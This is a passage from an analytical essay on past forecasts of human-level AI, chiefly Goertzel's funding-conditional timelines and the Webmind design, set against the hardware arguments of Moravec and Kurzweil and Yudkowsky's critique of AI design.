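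Judging how far to trust a trend is hard when nobody knows exactly what produces it. Armstrong and colleagues developed tools for judging AI predictions and tried them on Kurzweil's. One check suited to trends is "counterfactual resiliency", in which the forecaster imagines that some past event had turned out differently, as it easily might have, and asks whether the trend would have survived. If a small change to history would have altered the trend, equally ordinary events could alter it in the future.

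Moravec's own data allow a rough version of this check. The computing power that a given sum could buy rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, so the doubling time fell from about four years to two. He associates the change with the electronic computers that appeared during the Second World War. Without the war, those machines might have come later. Anyone in 1940 who had extended the earlier pace would have underestimated the computers of 1980 by a factor of a thousand. Improvement of some kind looks resilient, because it continued as engineers went from gears to vacuum tubes to transistors to chips, but the rate of improvement, on which the predicted date depends, looks less so.

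Shrinking budgets held the computing power available to AI researchers flat from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. Moravec traces the budgets to political events: the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 brought AI defence money, and the end of the Vietnam War took much of it away. This trend could have looked quite different if the Cold War had gone differently. His forecast for a $1,000 machine depends much less on such events.

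### The missing program

Researchers with fast hardware still need to know what program to run on it. Moravec's adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, thought in the 1970s that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI. He believed the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, forecasters can't use a chart of computer prices to predict when AI will arrive.

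Moravec replied that AI programs had improved whenever researchers got faster machines. A program could follow a white line at a million instructions a second, track complex patches of grey at ten million, as smart bombs did, and follow a road at a hundred million. Software for reading printed text became good when ordinary computers reached ten million instructions a second, and at a hundred million it could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He expected learning to take over more and more of the programmer's work.

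In his published exchange with Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked what was supposed to drive this progress. If it was the power of the typical researcher's computer, he argued, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Few people would expect that to work, which suggests that the number of researchers and their ideas also matter. Moravec's answers show that he did not think hardware was enough. He wanted robots to develop from the bottom up in stages that paralleled the evolution of the brain, and he thought they would need terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

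Chess provides evidence both for and against Moravec's theory. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs advanced far ahead of the rest of AI, as the theory would predict. But Deep Blue, which had a thirtieth of the human brain's computing power by Moravec's estimate, could only play chess.

Drew McDermott criticized Kurzweil's version of the argument in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Among other things, he objected to the idea that AIs would reach the Singularity by repeatedly improving themselves. Goertzel replied in the same journal with *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He found these objections "wanting" and praised Kurzweil for working out in detail one plausible scenario, in which human-level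 AI first arrives through emulation of the human brain.

But Goertzel also thought Kurzweil had concentrated on one route among several. He proposed an alternative in which the first human-level AI would have a mind unlike a person's and would operate in virtual worlds. If the program need not resemble a brain, the brain's operations per second are at best a loose guide to the computing power it needs, and therefore to when it could be built. Forecasters who relied on a better design could also arrive at earlier dates. In 2007 Voss predicted human-level AI in less than ten years, and probably less than five, because he thought other researchers were taking unnecessarily difficult routes.

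Yudkowsky himself later attacked Moravec's method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", which includes an imaginary conversation in which Moravec defends a forecast of strong AI around 2010. The fictional Moravec argues that even two order-of-magnitude errors in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years. Yudkowsky accepts that the hardware forecast was nearly right, but not that it was a reason to expect AI in 2010. The arrival of AI depends on several causes acting through several steps, so a forecaster can be right about one of them and still have no idea of the date.

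This is a fair objection to treating a hardware date as the date of AI. It applies to Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast, which he had brought forward partly by lowering his estimate of the computing power required. It applies less to Moravec's 1998 paper, which put brain-equivalent power in cheap machines in the 2020s. But Moravec expected intelligence to follow the hardware closely, and by 2005 the fastest supercomputers had passed his estimate of the brain's computing power without producing human-level intelligence. He could answer that nobody was using them to build AI, so his view isn't properly tested until researchers have such power cheaply.

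### The dates in 2026

Yudkowsky's range ended in 2020 without the greater-than-human intelligence he expected, and Voss's ten-year forecast ended in 2017. The other main dates have not passed. Moravec expected cheap hardware before 2030, Vinge would be surprised only if greater-than-human intelligence arrived after 2030, and Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is almost two decades away.

The wager runs until 2029. In 2014, the chatbot Eugene Goostman passed a different version of the Turing test from the one in the wager. Kurzweil talked to it, found it lacking and posted the transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims of success before a real one.

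The wager was still undecided on 30 October 2025. Barnett's question on the prediction site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020), had drawn 525 forecasters by that date, and they put the chance at 85%. Kurzweil can win as soon as a computer passes the test, but Kapor has to wait until the term ends.

Winning the bet would show that Kurzweil's date was right, but not necessarily his reasoning. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and a program built another way could also win it for him.

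## Who said it could be done in ten years, and on what conditions?

Most of the decade's conditional timelines came from Goertzel. He made them in articles, talks, interviews and online discussions from 2001 to 2010, and he kept changing what he predicted, how long it would take and how much effort it would need.

| Date | Event | Time | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | A first general system | 18–24 months | The team finds new funding |
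| April 2001 | The system can rewrite its own code | A couple of years after that | The same |
| 2006 | A "positive Singularity" | Ten years | We really try |
| Early 2007 | Powerful AGI, built by anyone | By 2020 | A concerted funding effort |
| Early 2007 | Powerful AGI, built by Novamente | Five years | Enough funding, and everything goes right |
| October 2007 | The Singularity | By 2020, conceivably 2015 | A concerted focus, starting at once |
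| 2008 | Human-level AI | 3–10 years | Adequate funding |
| October 2010 | A program with a toddler's abilities | Five years, perhaps three, perhaps seven or eight | $25 million |

### From two years to ten

The 2001 estimate was for a fairly specific program, Webmind. Goertzel wanted its first version to converse in simple English, learn what its users liked, report on its own state, and predict economic data from numbers and news. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment, and he thought a program that did all this on the internet would meet that definition. He thought the team should be able to let the program rewrite its own source code a couple of years later, and that this might well set off the Singularity.

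He stated the funding condition only for the first version, but it also applied to the later stages because he counted them from that version. A year's delay in finding investors would therefore have delayed every stage by a year. If the money had come in April 2001, the program would, on his schedule, have been rewriting itself by about the spring of 2005.

In 2006, Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". His talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, was called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try" (*Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*). At the 2009 summit, he recalled the 2006 talk and said he now had just seven years left, according to a blogger for the magazine The New Atlantis (2009). The blogger also mentioned the caveat about really trying, and noted that Goertzel ended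 by asking for money and C++ programmers.

Ten years from 2006, nine from 2007 and seven from 2009 all end in 2016. A conditional timeline should get shorter only if someone is meeting the condition. If the work needed ten years of serious effort in 2006, and nobody had begun by 2009, it still needed ten years. Goertzel said in 2008 that Novamente had never been well funded. He may have meant the countdown partly as a joke, and the "seven years" is a blogger's paraphrase. But anyone who heard all three talks could reasonably have written down 2016 as the forecast and forgotten the condition.

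The event he forecast also varied. "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", another of his titles, puts human-level AI ten years away, not the Singularity, although in 2001 he had expected a few years to pass between human-level machines and far superior ones.

### The disagreement with Kurzweil

In a talk that he introduced as a "potshot" at some of Kurzweil's predictions, Goertzel (2007) gave separate dates for two routes to general AI. The first was to learn how the brain works and copy its processes. He guessed that this would take until around 2040, because neuroscientists did not yet understand higher-level cognition at all. The second was to build the system with the methods of computer science, using cognitive science as inspiration. He thought this could quite possibly produce powerful AGI by 2020 if funders made a concerted effort, which he said they were not doing.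 He said Novamente could do it in five years "if we got enough funding and everything went right".

Goertzel thus expected Kurzweil's route to succeed about a decade later than Kurzweil's date of 2029. Goertzel's early date depended on funding for the other route, which he considered riskier because the designers might not be clever enough and their designs might fail. But that route did not require waiting for neuroscientists to map the brain.

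Goertzel's two dates roughly match the two halves of the probability formula. The year 2020 corresponds to P(AI by t | F), the case in which the funding comes, and 2040 is the closest he came to giving a date for the case in which it doesn't. Someone who thought funding unlikely but otherwise trusted Goertzel completely should have expected human-level AI later than Kurzweil did.

Goertzel claimed little precision for these figures. He said that 2020 was "not quite out of a hat" but would seem so because he had no time to explain his reasoning, and he joked that the number had a nice ring to it. He also said that predicting what will happen is much easier than predicting when, and that Microsoft couldn't tell how long the next version of Windows would take.

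He was more cautious still in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, where he replied to Kurzweil and McDermott that year. According to Proulx (2007), Goertzel objected that people tend to be overconfident and that Kurzweil should have attached confidence intervals to his predictions. He preferred to lay out several scenarios, including dead ends, and concluded that AGI might be achievable "within our lifetimes", a far looser estimate than the one in his talk. His own dates also lack confidence intervals. He later gave a range of 3 to 10 years, but did not say how likely it was to be correct.

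Earlier in 2007, Goertzel had given 2020 as his date for powerful AGI, but in October he was bolder. In Nason's interview *Ben Goertzel* (2007), he said that a Singularity by 2015 was "not an absurdity" and that one by 2020 should be "patently achievable" given a concerted focus "now". He added that none of this was inevitable and that he saw no good reason why it couldn't happen. That is close to the weakest sense of "could", while "patently achievable" is much stronger, so it is hard to derive a probability from the two together.

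### What it would cost

In April 2007, Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* reported Goertzel's claim that an effort like the wartime atomic bomb programme could produce viable general AI in less than a decade. The writer noted that the head of an AI company probably had a vested interest in saying so.

By 2008 Goertzel was asking for far less. He had started OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, and in an online discussion he said it was reasonably likely that human-level AI could be created in "3-10 years" using the project's main design, OpenCogPrime. He thought it would not take a Manhattan Project to find out with reasonable certainty whether the design was adequate, and that $10 million a year for a decade would be ample. If the team worked very carefully and avoided too much bad luck, he thought $1.5 million a year might be enough to go at full speed and get amazing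 results in as little as three years.

The larger figure, $100 million in all, would pay to settle whether the design could work. The smaller one, $4.5 million over three years, would pay for "amazing results", which he left undefined. Neither was an estimate of what human-level AI would cost. He also thought that volunteers might reach the end goal without funding, though he considered this a particularly difficult path. If so, money was not strictly a condition of success but made it faster and more likely, and testing the claim would require knowing by how much.

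The fullest statement of the condition came in a blog post of October 2010. Goertzel (2010), in *what would it take to move rapidly*, described the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress:

- ten AI developers
- five programmers to make OpenCog run efficiently across many machines
- five people for robotics and five to build a virtual world
- a system administrator, two testers, a project manager and someone to keep the documentation in order
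- Goertzel, his long-time collaborator Cassio Pennachin and a business manager

That makes 33 people, who would cost about $4.3 million a year at an average of $130,000 each, including overheads. He rounded this up to $5 million a year to cover computers and an office, and assumed five years of work, for a total of $25 million. He estimated the total at $35 million in Silicon Valley, $13 million in a cheaper country such as Brazil or China, and $10 million if the team there also hired fewer Americans.

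In return for the $25 million, Goertzel offered an "AGI toddler", a program with a robotic or virtual body that could respond sensibly to a request to build something surprising out of blocks. He bet that five years would be enough. It might take three, or seven to eight, but even in the slow case he expected enough dramatic progress within three to five years to persuade funders to continue. The team would then teach and study the toddler and use it to make further progress. When a reader took the toddler for the final product, Goertzel replied that getting from there to a Nobel-winning scientist might not take very much longer, but he gave no number of years for that stage.

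This offer was more modest than his 2001 one. The nearest equivalent to the toddler then was the first version of Webmind, which he also expected to be well below human level and to need teaching. He had allowed at most two years for it, but in 2010 he allowed about five for the toddler, despite nine more years of thought and part-time programming. The comparison is loose because the two programs were meant to do different things, but his estimate for a first stage appears to have grown with experience.

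Goertzel, however, wrote in the post that his answer had hardly changed in five years and probably wouldn't change much in the next five. That is what one would expect if the timeline depended on funding that hadn't arrived, but it fits badly with the countdown to 2016. His progress reports also suggest that the project was moving slowly. In early 2007 he described Novamente as maybe 40% implemented. In 2010 he gave the same figure for CogPrime, his new name for the design, though he warned that the figure depended on how one measured. The finished parts were largely those that had been useful in paid projects for Novamente's customers.

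### Did he always assume funding?

During the 2008 discussion, Goertzel said that as far as he could recall, every projection he had made about his own work reaching human-level AI had assumed adequate funding.

The other statements mostly support him. In 2001 he put the condition at the start of the sentence, and in the 2007 talk he attached it to Novamente's five years. The date of 2040 had no such condition, but it concerned other people's work. In 2008, though, he gave the 3 to 10 years in one paragraph and explained the funding assumption in the next, so anyone who quoted only the first paragraph would have made a conditional timeline look like a prediction.

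The October 2007 interview is harder to reconcile with his recollection. Goertzel told Nason that Novamente planned to build its AGI and teach it in virtual worlds, "assuming funding holds up" and the business and technical sides worked out. He added that this all seemed to be happening at the time, so a reader would have concluded that the condition was being met and the forecast period had begun. The following year he wrote that Novamente had never had adequate funding. Both statements can be true if the company had enough money to survive but not enough to carry out the plan at full speed. But in 2007 he had not told Nason's readers how much funding full speed would require. Until he published the 2010 budget, outsiders had little basis for judging whether the condition had been met.

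He allowed one exception, Webmind, which he described in 2008 as well funded for a brief period. By his 2010 account, it had a 45-person AGI research team from 1998 to 2001. That is more people than the 33 he later asked for, but they did not have the five years he also asked for.

Goertzel's forecast depended on Novamente's design as well as on money. He told Nason that most past AGI projects had failed for purely conceptual reasons, not for lack of hardware or funding. He believed that Novamente had the design right and knew of nobody else who did. His claim that $25 million would produce an AI toddler therefore applied only to his own laboratory, and an investor who doubted the design had no reason to accept the timeline.

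### How wrong the estimate could be

Goertzel also said in 2008 that he would still consider the work roughly as worthwhile if he found out that his time estimate was off by a factor of five. If it was off by a factor of ten, he would seriously consider working on brain scanning, quantum computing hardware or a totally different AGI design.

A fivefold error would stretch Goertzel's 3 to 10 years to 15 to 50, or 2023 to 2058 if counted from 2008. A tenfold error would stretch it to 30 to 100 years, making 2038 the earliest date. In 2007 he had guessed that copying the brain would succeed around 2040. With a tenfold error, his own design would at best arrive at about the same time, and he would have little reason to prefer it. Goertzel did not set out this calculation, but it would explain why he drew the line where he did.

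He was using the estimate to choose between projects, so it only had to show that his design was likely to be quicker than the alternatives. He said the important thing was knowing what needed to be done, not exactly how long it would take. The timing would matter more to an investor, because at $5 million a year, a five-year project that takes 25 years costs $125 million instead of $25 million. Someone who wanted to know whether to expect human-level AI by 2018 would also learn very little from the estimate, since he was content for the work to take five times as long.

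By 2010 Goertzel had spoken to a fair number of people who could afford to fund the project. He wrote that many were interested and would have paid for it if they had been confident it would succeed. But if they asked an AI expert at the local university, they would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. If they opened Kurzweil's book, they would find a forecast of 2029 and, as investors, would start to worry about it around 2025. Kurzweil's unconditional prediction was thus discouraging the funding that Goertzel's own timeline depended on.

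He concluded that, barring luck, he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration that would startle people into taking the field seriously, as the Soviet satellite had done for space flight. He would struggle to build one without substantial funding, which he called a chicken-and-egg problem, so by his own account the condition was unlikely to be met soon. Ten years later his forecast still depended on funding. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) quotes him as expecting human-level AGI in five to seven years if his newest project could raise a reasonable amount.

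### Other people's conditions

Moravec's Apollo-scale project of 1974 would also have taken about ten years, but would have cost roughly a hundred times Goertzel's 2010 budget. Moravec wanted the money for hardware, whereas Goertzel believed that existing computers were sufficient and that he mainly needed to pay programmers.

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain simulation project, also gave a ten-year figure. In 2009 he announced that building a human brain was not impossible and that "we can do it in 10 years", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. He states no funding condition in that quotation, though "can" is ambiguous. He had been much more cautious in 2006, when he said that the project would probably "outlive all of us" and that a biologically accurate software copy of the brain might not be finished in his listeners'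 lifetime, according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*.

It is also unclear what would have counted as success. When an IBM researcher announced that his team had simulated a cat brain, Markram called the work a hoax. Specialists would probably also have disagreed about whether someone had built a human brain.

Even enthusiasts did not generally expect AGI within ten years. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee asked the audience how many thought people could achieve it in that time. The blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) estimated that about a fifth raised their hands, and Arel was surprised that there were so few. A show of hands is a crude measure, and Arel had not asked them to assume any special funding. But they had chosen to attend a conference on the Singularity, and he spent his talk trying to persuade them.

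John McCarthy still held that the field lacked ideas, not computing power. In answers written for lay readers, McCarthy (2007) said that most AI researchers believed human-level AI required new fundamental ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when it would arrive. He added that a few people thought they could reach it by writing many more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast collections of facts. A funding condition makes sense for that approach, because more money pays for more programmers.

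Goertzel could accept nearly all of this. He also thought earlier projects had failed because their ideas were wrong. But he believed he already had the right ideas, and that what remained was mostly work whose cost he could estimate.

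## Why was ten years of funded work thought to be enough?

Goertzel thought that building a general intelligence had become an engineering job. Five premises, spread over several of his articles and talks, supported this belief:

1. Computers had recently become powerful enough.
2. Almost nobody had seriously tried to build a general intelligence, so the absence of one proved little.
3. He and his colleagues had a complete design, and only had to program it, tune it and teach it.
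4. Software needs no slow laboratory work, unlike nanotechnology or brain scanning.
5. People who believe a problem is solvable are more likely to solve it.

The premises about hardware, design and laboratory work are reasons to expect fast progress. The other two are meant to explain why nobody has built such a machine already. The argument would support five years or twenty as well as ten, so the length of the forecast came from Goertzel's own sense of how long the engineering would take.

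### Hardware that was "barely adequate"

When Goertzel first thought about building Webmind, he expected to need a new kind of computer. *Webmind's Digital Environment* (Goertzel and Goertzel) describes how he imagined a biological machine that would grow its own memory as it thought, but found that the technology was at least a couple of decades away. He then looked into massively parallel supercomputers, which do many things at once, as the brain does. These already existed, but they were rare and would have been hard for him to get access to.

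By April 2001 Goertzel had settled on ordinary PCs. He wrote that hardware "barely adequate" for a comprehensive AI system now existed for the first time. He also blamed earlier, weaker computers for the state of AI theory, arguing that researchers had adapted to them by studying one narrow aspect of the mind at a time.

He thought a cluster of a few dozen powerful PCs could run almost everything in his design. The exceptions were real-time conversation, which he thought a single supercomputer could probably handle, and schema learning, his name for learning procedures for perceiving, acting and thinking. He planned to spread schema learning over thousands or even millions of PCs on the internet, using a companion system called Webworld.

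The PCs were adequate for everything except the two abilities that mattered most to his schedule. Conversation came first on his list of goals for the program. He expected superhuman intelligence to come from the program rewriting its own code, which he described as a special case of schema learning.

If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was about right, Goertzel expected his program to use computing power far more efficiently than the brain does. If the cluster had 36 PCs, each performing a billion operations a second, it would have had roughly 1/2,800 of the power Moravec attributed to the brain. At the doubling times Bostrom used, 12 and 18 months, a cluster of that size would reach Moravec's figure in about 2012 or 2018. A million PCs would have exceeded it tenfold in 2001, but only on jobs that need little data and no quick answer. The cluster's shortfall doesn't refute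 Goertzel, because he was not copying the brain.

The experience of Goertzel's team gave some reason for doubt. They were redesigning the program because the existing version was probably too slow, and needed too much memory, to run all the code they had written for its core. Goertzel had also heard the complaint that computers were still too weak for a design like his, and he admitted that it "scares me a little bit too".

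### How many people had tried

Goertzel used Peter Voss's estimate to explain why nobody had succeeded. Voss started with 10,000 researchers and excluded the 80% who prefer specialised problems, then 80% of the remainder because they are pushed towards other work, then 80% of those left because they start from wrong premises. That leaves 80 people.

The result is sensitive to the percentages. If each were 70%, 270 people would remain, and if each were 90%, only 10 would. Few people remain in any of these cases, so the estimate plausibly describes a neglected subject. But the last cut removes 320 researchers who were trying to build a general intelligence. Voss excluded them because he disagreed with them, so that cut does not measure neglect.

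The same difficulty affects the survey of rival projects in Goertzel's 2001 article:

- Cyc began as an attempt to create AI by writing down all common-sense knowledge in formal logic. He thought it had given up on that goal and produced a somewhat useful database.
- The company Thinking Machines built the Connection Machine, a massively parallel computer meant for AI, but had no equally detailed plan for the mind that would run on it.
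- Soar, a system begun by the AI pioneer Allen Newell as a unified theory of cognition, had become a tool for testing theories in limited domains.
- The Cog project at MIT was building up from animal-like perception and movement. He thought this might work, but only after decades.
- Japan's Fifth Generation project was, in his view, the only significant attempt to put all the pieces together. He thought it failed because it had no underlying theory of mind.

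A sceptic could use this list as evidence that capable people had tried several approaches and found the problem much harder than they expected. Goertzel replied that all of these projects had lacked a sound overall design. He complained that the AI world had wrongly concluded from the Japanese failure that researchers should not try to build integrated systems at all.

If he was right about the missing designs, the earlier failures are weak evidence against Webmind. But readers have to accept that Webmind's design was better before they can dismiss those attempts, so the claim that almost nobody had tried adds little for those who doubt the design.

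### A complete design

Goertzel began with the "psynet model", a theory he had developed as an academic. It describes the mind as a self-organising system of many small agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. In Webmind, these agents became software objects. Nodes stood for things such as texts, concepts and series of data, and links stood for relationships such as similarity or logical implication. Webmind had about 100 types of node and a dozen types of link. Specialised modules for language, memory, reasoning and other abilities all worked on this same kind of network.

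Goertzel thought that the best way to build one mental ability in isolation was often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind. His account of forgetting shows why the parts might depend on one another. A mind with limited memory can't keep every observation of a bird, so it keeps the generalisation that birds fly. Even if it has no memory of a falling bird, it can combine this with another generalisation, that flying objects can fall, and conclude that birds can fall. A mind that remembered everything would have less need to reason. The programmers working on memory and reasoning would therefore have to design them together.

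This integration made the design hard to test. Goertzel expected general intelligence to emerge only when the parts ran together, but the program was too slow for the team to try all of them in realistic situations or interesting combinations. His confidence rested mainly on how well the ideas fitted. He wrote that the different aspects of the mind now fitted together conceptually "in a wonderfully seamless way", and that the design covered every major aspect of the mind that psychologists and brain scientists study. Such coverage didn't show that the design's methods would work.

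Goertzel expected three main challenges before the first version was finished. The team had to make the program run faster and use less memory, give it enough knowledge to speed up its learning, and find good values for its many parameters. The parameters interacted in ways that were hard to sort out, and the program was so complex that the team ended up tuning and debugging it at the same time. Goertzel planned to tune each module separately and use the results as starting values for the whole. This had worked in some cases, and he thought it very likely to work in general.

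The second version was supposed to understand its own source code well enough to improve it. For that it would need to control long chains of mathematical reasoning and know a good deal about algorithms. Goertzel thought his team could teach it to control the reasoning by giving it increasingly difficult problems. He treated this as a continuation of the existing work, but nobody had taught a program to do it, so it looks more like an open research question.

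*Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), a more personal essay from the same month, gives further reasons for caution. Goertzel recalls that real machine intelligence was already taking longer than he had projected when Webmind was less than a year old. He had built simple prototypes but had no experience of large-scale software engineering, and the work turned out to involve many hard engineering problems beyond the concept itself. He had also spent years trying and failing to turn his ideas into a rigorous mathematical theory of the mind.

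Webmind's funding also was not much evidence that its work would succeed, because it did not show that outsiders had checked the design. According to Goertzel, a few early investors understood what the company was attempting, but most simply saw clever people doing something exciting during a boom. A partner at its first venture-capital firm recommended the company to others as a "cocktail party investment", which would give them something to talk about even if it failed.

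### Grind and insight

A ten-year forecast makes sense if the remaining work is grind, which money can buy, rather than insight. Armstrong and Sotala count some creative work as grind. Video games, for example, need original design as well as programming, yet companies' release dates, though often too optimistic, are rarely absurd. Moore's law is perhaps the extreme case, since the efforts of a great many engineers average out to fairly steady growth.

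The timing of an insight is even harder to predict in AI than in mathematics. Mathematicians working on the Riemann hypothesis at least know what they have to prove, whereas AI researchers don't know which insights they are missing. Prediction would be somewhat easier if any one of several insights could lead to AI, but a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming that.

Armstrong and Sotala therefore accept a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster makes a good case that grind is all that remains. They find that many forecasters who reason from Moore's law to AI leave this step out. Goertzel included it, and his case was his complete design. Without that design, the ten years of funding would go toward looking for ideas.

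The effect of this premise can be put in a formula. Let q be the chance that the design needs no further insight, g the chance that a funded team finishes it within ten years if so, and s the chance that a funded team succeeds in that time if an insight is missing. As before, F means that the funding comes. Then:

P(AI within ten years | F) = q · g + (1 − q) · s

If a project has a 70% chance of success when its design is right and a 5% chance when it is wrong, someone who is 90% sure of the design would put the overall chance at 63.5%, and someone who is 10% sure would put it at 11.5%. A larger budget that raised the 70% to 90% and left the 5% unchanged would add 18 points to the first estimate and 2 to the second. So two people can agree on how much money would help the engineering and still disagree about whether to spend it. McCarthy, who thought AI still needed fundamental ideas, would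 have put the chance that the design was right close to zero.

Yudkowsky's view in 2008 was close to McCarthy's. In the online discussion where Goertzel gave his range of 3 to 10 years, Yudkowsky said that a well-funded group of promising researchers might, with luck, be ready to start writing code in less than a decade. He also suggested that if science kept up its current pace, Friendly AI would probably become a six-month project for one graduate student within 100 years. He thought the hard part was the century of science needed before that project.

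Grind can lead to insight, because people often get ideas from building things that fail. Goertzel's team, for example, had learned which processes it wanted partly by experimenting with a very general program. Money can pay for more attempts and so raise s. That is a reason to fund the work, but it doesn't support a particular date, because nobody knows how many attempts an insight will take.

Webmind's first schedule had already slipped. Even if only routine work remained, Goertzel was badly placed to estimate how long it would take, because the project was his own. Psychologists use the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late.

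### The dispute over "Dreams of AI Design"

In *Dreams of AI Design* (2008), Yudkowsky explained how a design can feel complete to its author without explaining intelligence. People have lived inside a mind all their lives, but the brain does nearly all of its work out of their sight. When they see a box in a diagram labelled with a mental ability, they imagine using that ability themselves, and so feel they know what is in the box. A computer can't fill the gap this way, so someone has to supply the procedure.

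Yudkowsky illustrated the mistake with Aristotle, who thought that the brain cooled the blood and that this made people calmer and more contemplative than animals. An AI designer who believed this might try to make a computer thoughtful by cooling it. A modern designer might draw a box for a great many neurons and an arrow labelled "emergence". Yudkowsky thought this was no better, because the designer would still have to imagine a contemplative person to predict what a contemplative machine would do.

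He contrasted such diagrams with real progress, which replaces a psychological term with something a machine can compute. A chess programmer can replace the instruction to "choose good moves" with a search tree, in which the program works through possible moves and the opponent's best replies. Bayes's theorem does something similar for "evidence" by specifying how much an observation should change a probability. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did this for causation. His work explains why someone who hears a burglar alarm stops believing there was a burglar after learning of a small earthquake.

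In an essay, Yudkowsky advised readers to refuse venture capital to anyone who said an AI would do things "just like humans". He wanted designers to explain what their program would do, and why, without using people as an example. The essay does not mention Goertzel, but readers brought up his work in the discussion.

The objection applies to some parts of Goertzel's design better than to others. Webmind spread activation through its network using a variant of standard neural-network mathematics, drew conclusions using rules for uncertain logic, and created new procedures by recombining and mutating old ones. These are computable procedures of the kind Yudkowsky asked for. But Goertzel expected general intelligence to emerge when the procedures worked together, and he supported this step mainly with comparisons, for example with single cells that combined into multicellular life. Such comparisons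 can't be used to calculate whether a particular collection of modules will become a mind.

Goertzel replied that he had no mathematical proof that his design would work for human-level AI and no rigorous calculation behind his time estimate. He said he was relying on his best judgement and had discussed the issues with many knowledgeable people. He accepted that he could be mistaken, but denied that he had made "a naive or stupid mistake" or any simple cognitive error.

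This was candid, but it did not answer the objection. Yudkowsky had described an error that feels like understanding to the person who makes it, so Goertzel would probably have been just as confident if he had made that error. His better answer was that he wanted the money to build the system and find out.

Yudkowsky's standard may also be too strict. In *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later discussion of another of his posts, a commenter objected that people can build things they don't understand, and that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that outperform other methods even though nobody understands them. If so, engineers might build an intelligent machine before anyone can explain intelligence. But people trust such algorithms after seeing them perform well, and Goertzel had no comparable results for his system as a whole, so the objection supports him less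 than it seems to.

### Software without a laboratory

Goertzel expected programmers to reach general AI before neuroscientists could, partly because a programmer can change a program and run it again the same day, while a researcher in brain scanning or nanotechnology may first have to build a new instrument.

Webmind did not get the full benefit of this advantage. The team had to run the program repeatedly to find good parameter values, and Goertzel reported that it was so slow that this testing took unacceptably long. Faster computers would have helped with testing, but less with teaching, which he considered essential. He described the finished program as "an unformed infant" that people would have to teach much as they teach a young child.

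He had worked out in some detail how this would happen. A teacher would chat with the program, which he called Baby Webmind, in a text window and press buttons to reward or punish it. Its happiness would rise when it received rewards, when it discovered something interesting and when the people talking to it were happy. At first its world would consist of computer files, on which it could perform a few dozen operations. The teachers would adjust what made it happy as it matured, which he expected to take continuing experiments the first time.

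Lessons with a human teacher run at human speed, and hiring more programmers doesn't shorten them. The time needed to teach the first program might not matter much in the long run, because people can copy a program once it has learned something, but it matters for a forecast of when that first program will be ready. Goertzel's schedule left little time for teaching. He expected the first moderately intelligent conversations in 2002 if his team found money quickly.

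In early 2007, according to Goertzel, the Novamente team was teaching its program to control a figure in a simulated world. The lessons included playing fetch and a test of whether the program remembered that a hidden object still existed, an ability that the psychologist Jean Piaget studied in infants. Much work remained, though little of it required a laboratory. The slow progress is weak evidence that teaching takes too long, because the project had been spare-time work since 2001 and had only just gained three full-time staff.

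### The student who came late to class

Goertzel used a story about the mathematician George Dantzig to show that belief in success matters. In a 1986 interview quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, Dantzig recalled that as a first-year graduate student at Berkeley, he arrived late to a class taught by the statistician Jerzy Neyman and copied two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. He found them a little harder than usual, handed in his solutions after a few days and apologised for the delay. About six weeks later, Neyman woke him early on a Sunday, excited about publishing one of the solutions. The problems were famous unsolved ones, and Neyman later accepted the solutions as Dantzig's thesis.

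Goertzel quoted a line in which Dantzig says that if he had known this, he would probably have become discouraged and never solved them. In the interview, however, Dantzig was summarising the moral of a sermon. He had told the story to the television preacher Robert Schuller, who embellished it in a book on positive thinking. In Schuller's version, the homework became a ten-question exam with two problems that Einstein had been unable to solve.

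The true story is still weak evidence. If a thousand students had mistaken unsolved problems for homework and 999 had given up, people would still tell only the story of the one who succeeded. To learn whether belief helps, one would have to compare the failure rates of people who thought a problem was solvable and equally able people who did not.

Another detail in Dantzig's account weakens the moral. Around 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald was about to publish a paper when someone pointed out that its main result was the same as Dantzig's second solution, and the two men became joint authors. Wald had reached the result without mistaking it for homework, so the mistake was not needed to solve the problem.

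AI also differs from the problems on Neyman's blackboard, which were stated precisely and could evidently be solved with the mathematics of the time. Researchers who lack a method can't make up for it with confidence. The Dartmouth group of 1956 was about as confident as researchers can be, and it still badly underestimated the work. The premise is more convincing as a claim about who chooses to work on the problem. People who think human-level AI is centuries away will not spend their careers on it, so a field of pessimists may overlook a solution that is within reach. This supports Voss's explanation for why so few people worked on general intelligence, but it gives no reason to expect success within ten years.

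### Hardware and design in hindsight

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks. Their developers train a fairly uniform network on enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of numerical weights to improve its outputs. They do not write separate rules for the many kinds of mental activity that Goertzel listed. These systems are much more general than any AI that existed in 2001, whether or not they count as human-level.

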